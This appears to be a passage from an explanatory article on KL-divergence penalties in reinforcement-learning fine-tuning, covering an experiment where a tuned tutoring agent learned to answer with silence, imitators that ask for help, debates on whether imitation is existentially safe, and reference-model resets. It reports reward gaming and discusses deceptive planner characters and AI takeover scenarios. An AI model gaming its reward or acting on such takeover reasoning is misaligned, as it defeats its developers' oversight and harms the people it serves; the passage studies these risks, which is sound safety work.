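| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The researchers also doubled the episode length while keeping the total divergence budget fixed, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty turns became more frequent with a budget of 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with 10. Once the agent has used the divergence needed to switch, a longer conversation gives it more time to benefit, so the total divergence matters more here than the rate per token.

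The researchers judge that the result is "not catastrophic, but it is bad", and acknowledge that it confirms only part of their argument. The theorem relies on the search for high reward having a short description. Silence is a simple behaviour, but its simplicity doesn't come from being optimal.

The researchers are guessing how far the agent moved from real people. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. That seems right for classrooms, but web text could contain badly formatted transcripts with empty turns. In that case, Mixtral may have imitated its data quite well, but the data were not a record of trusted teachers. The base model is a poor stand-in for a teacher either way, but the result supports the argument about Bayesian caution only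 if Mixtral imitated its data poorly.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to change the base policy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. The probabilities then sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

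Suppose there are two plausible models. One gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and the other gives them 90%, 5% and 5%. The imitator takes the first action 70% of the time, the second 5%, and the third never, and it asks for help the other 25% of the time.

If the correct model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. The log ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's is then always at least as large as its log ratio to the people's, so keeping the policy within 10 nats of the imitator also keeps it within 10 nats of the people. The policy therefore gives zero probability to anything people would never do. Rare human actions are still a problem, because 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-a-million action common.

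To keep the correct model in the set with 99% confidence, the designers must set the plausibility cutoff below a hundredth of the weight the imitator initially gave that model. They don't know this weight, so they must estimate it. A lower cutoff is safer but makes the imitator ask more questions. The questions still become rare, because the cube of the probability of asking has a finite sum over all time.

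In a toy example, the imitator replaced a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, and there were about half a million possible models of her choices. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client ever quit. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives a general reason for such designs. Most learning algorithms work by trial and error, which is acceptable only if every mistake can be repaired.

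The remedy is still only theoretical for language models, since the exact method is intractable and no state-of-the-art language model uses an approximation of it. Cohen and colleagues mention ensembles of networks as a possible step, but hesitate to recommend them where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might not include the model that matters. If the plausible models disagree enough, no policy has a small divergence from the imitator, so the agent has to stop and ask.

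The remedy also limits what the agent can achieve. Commenters on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which shares the paper's title, object that it works only until someone wants a system to do what people can't. One points out that a reward can extend further than behaviour does, since people can recognize a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps towards it. Another replies that wherever one can extrapolate a reward, one can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The first argument seems stronger for tasks with a checkable result. Cohen and colleagues concede much of the point, claiming only that their approach could lead to "decently-superhuman" performance.

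### The case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025), two of the same researchers, defend imitation without an optimizer in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They observe that no person has ever gained total control over humanity and that very few would accept human extinction if they had, so an imitator that gained such control and accepted extinction would be imitating people very badly.

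Cohen and Hutter also answer arguments that a good predictor might contain a dangerous planner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, argues that accurate prediction requires deciding where to direct attention, and that whatever subroutine makes these decisions could pursue accuracy by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subroutine's choices have only ever affected a computation. The simplest model of their consequences stops at the end of that computation, so the subroutine has no reason to consider effects on the outside world.

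The two positions are compatible because the danger comes from search. An imitator that gives the 50-bit behaviour a probability of one in $10^{15}$ will practically never produce it. If the behaviour earns one extra point of total reward, the Boltzmann policy at $\alpha=10$ produces it about twice in 100 billion occasions, and the probability reaches one half at $\alpha=34.7$. A low inverse temperature therefore protects against this failure as long as the total reward at stake is bounded.

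The argument from history is weaker than it looks, though. Nobody has total control over humanity partly because nobody has had the chance, so human data contain little evidence of what people would do with that chance, and an imitator has to extrapolate.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that conditioning a predictor on human conduct is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. A pure predictor optimizes each output for accuracy and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. It would turn the world into a supercomputer only if it were predicting an agent that would do so.

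### What a pretrained model can already imitate

That exception matters because pretraining data include strategists, fraudsters and fictional AI systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats the imitation of humans as a source of misaligned agency. A model that can already imitate a deceptive planner doesn't need the theorem's search program. If such a character directs one in 10,000 of the base model's continuations, a tuned policy can switch to it with a one-time KL divergence of 9.2 nats. The policy can then follow the base model's predictions without adding any more divergence, much as the silent teacher did.

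Conditioning can also select capable planners without anyone intending it. Suppose that capable AI systems wrote one in a thousand of the texts a model might be continuing, and that these systems solve a certain problem in half of their attempts, while people solve it in one attempt out of 10,000. If the text contains a solution, the probability that an AI system wrote it is 83%. The harder the task, the less the condition selects for ordinary human behavior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this a potentially fatal problem and suggests adding conditions that make a human author more likely.

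A model that imitates a human schemer also has the schemer's limits. The policy in the theorem is far more capable, because the idealized imitator includes programs that search for a near-optimal plan with no limit on computation. A real network contains no such program that a small change could activate. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the theorem describes present systems. Cohen and colleagues accept that their base model and training were both too weak to show the full failure. For now, the more realistic concern is that training amplifies a bad character that a human could have.

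Developers who want a model to find new solutions see the reference model's restraint as a defect. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the usual KL penalty only lets the policy reweight outputs the reference model already produces, and replaces it with the KL divergence in the opposite direction. This helps the policy explore but also weakens the restraint on exploits that the reference model rarely produces.

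### Prompts outside the penalty

The penalty also restrains a model only on the prompts where developers compute it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies Pinsker's inequality to unsafe responses. If the average divergence on a set of prompts is 0.02 nats, the rate of unsafe responses to those prompts can change by at most 10 percentage points. But training computed the penalty in a different context from plain chat, so the small divergences in the training logs do not limit how much that rate can change in chat. A change to the network's weights that hardly affects its answers to mathematics problems adds almost no penalty, but it could still alter how the model answers a dangerous request.

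### When the tuned model becomes the next reference

When each tuned model becomes the reference for the next round, as in Song and Zhu's planning experiment, the inverse temperatures add up. The divergence from the original model can then grow much faster than the sum of the divergences in each round. If rewards are normally distributed, the divergence grows with the square of the total inverse temperature, so eight rounds that each move the policy by 1 nat leave it 64 nats from the original model.

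The effect is clearer for rare responses. Suppose again that one response in a million earns one extra point, and that each round uses $\beta=0.5$ and reaches its optimum.

| Rounds | Probability of the rare response | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 14% | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 55% | 0.45 | 6.9 |
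| 8 | 90% | 0.30 | 12.1 |

Each of the eight rounds moves the model by at most half a nat, and the eight moves total less than one nat, yet the final model is 12.1 nats from the original. If every round had used the original reference and the same $\beta$, the response's probability would have stayed at 0.0007%. Real training may never sample the response in the early rounds, so this example is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

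Developers have good reasons to reset the reference anyway. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), long runs sometimes stalled while the divergence spiked, and one suffered a sharp drop on Codeforces, a test of competitive programming. Replacing the reference with a more recent model and clearing the optimizer's memory restored stable progress. *ARMOR* (2026) compares training without resets to resets after 80, 120 and 160 steps, and periodic resets reached a higher peak. The method also improved a model started from a checkpoint whose performance had already fallen, although starting from a better checkpoint gave a better final result.

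Later rounds may also have a different goal from earlier ones. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained models of several sizes for safety, then fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the models moved further from their safety-trained versions. The paper proposes training the model in the earlier round so that it keeps its reward under any later change within a certain KL divergence.

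A simpler precaution is to keep the original model and measure each new model's divergence from it, whatever reference the training uses. In the table, the divergence from the latest reference decreases from the seventh round to the eighth, while the divergence from the original nearly doubles.
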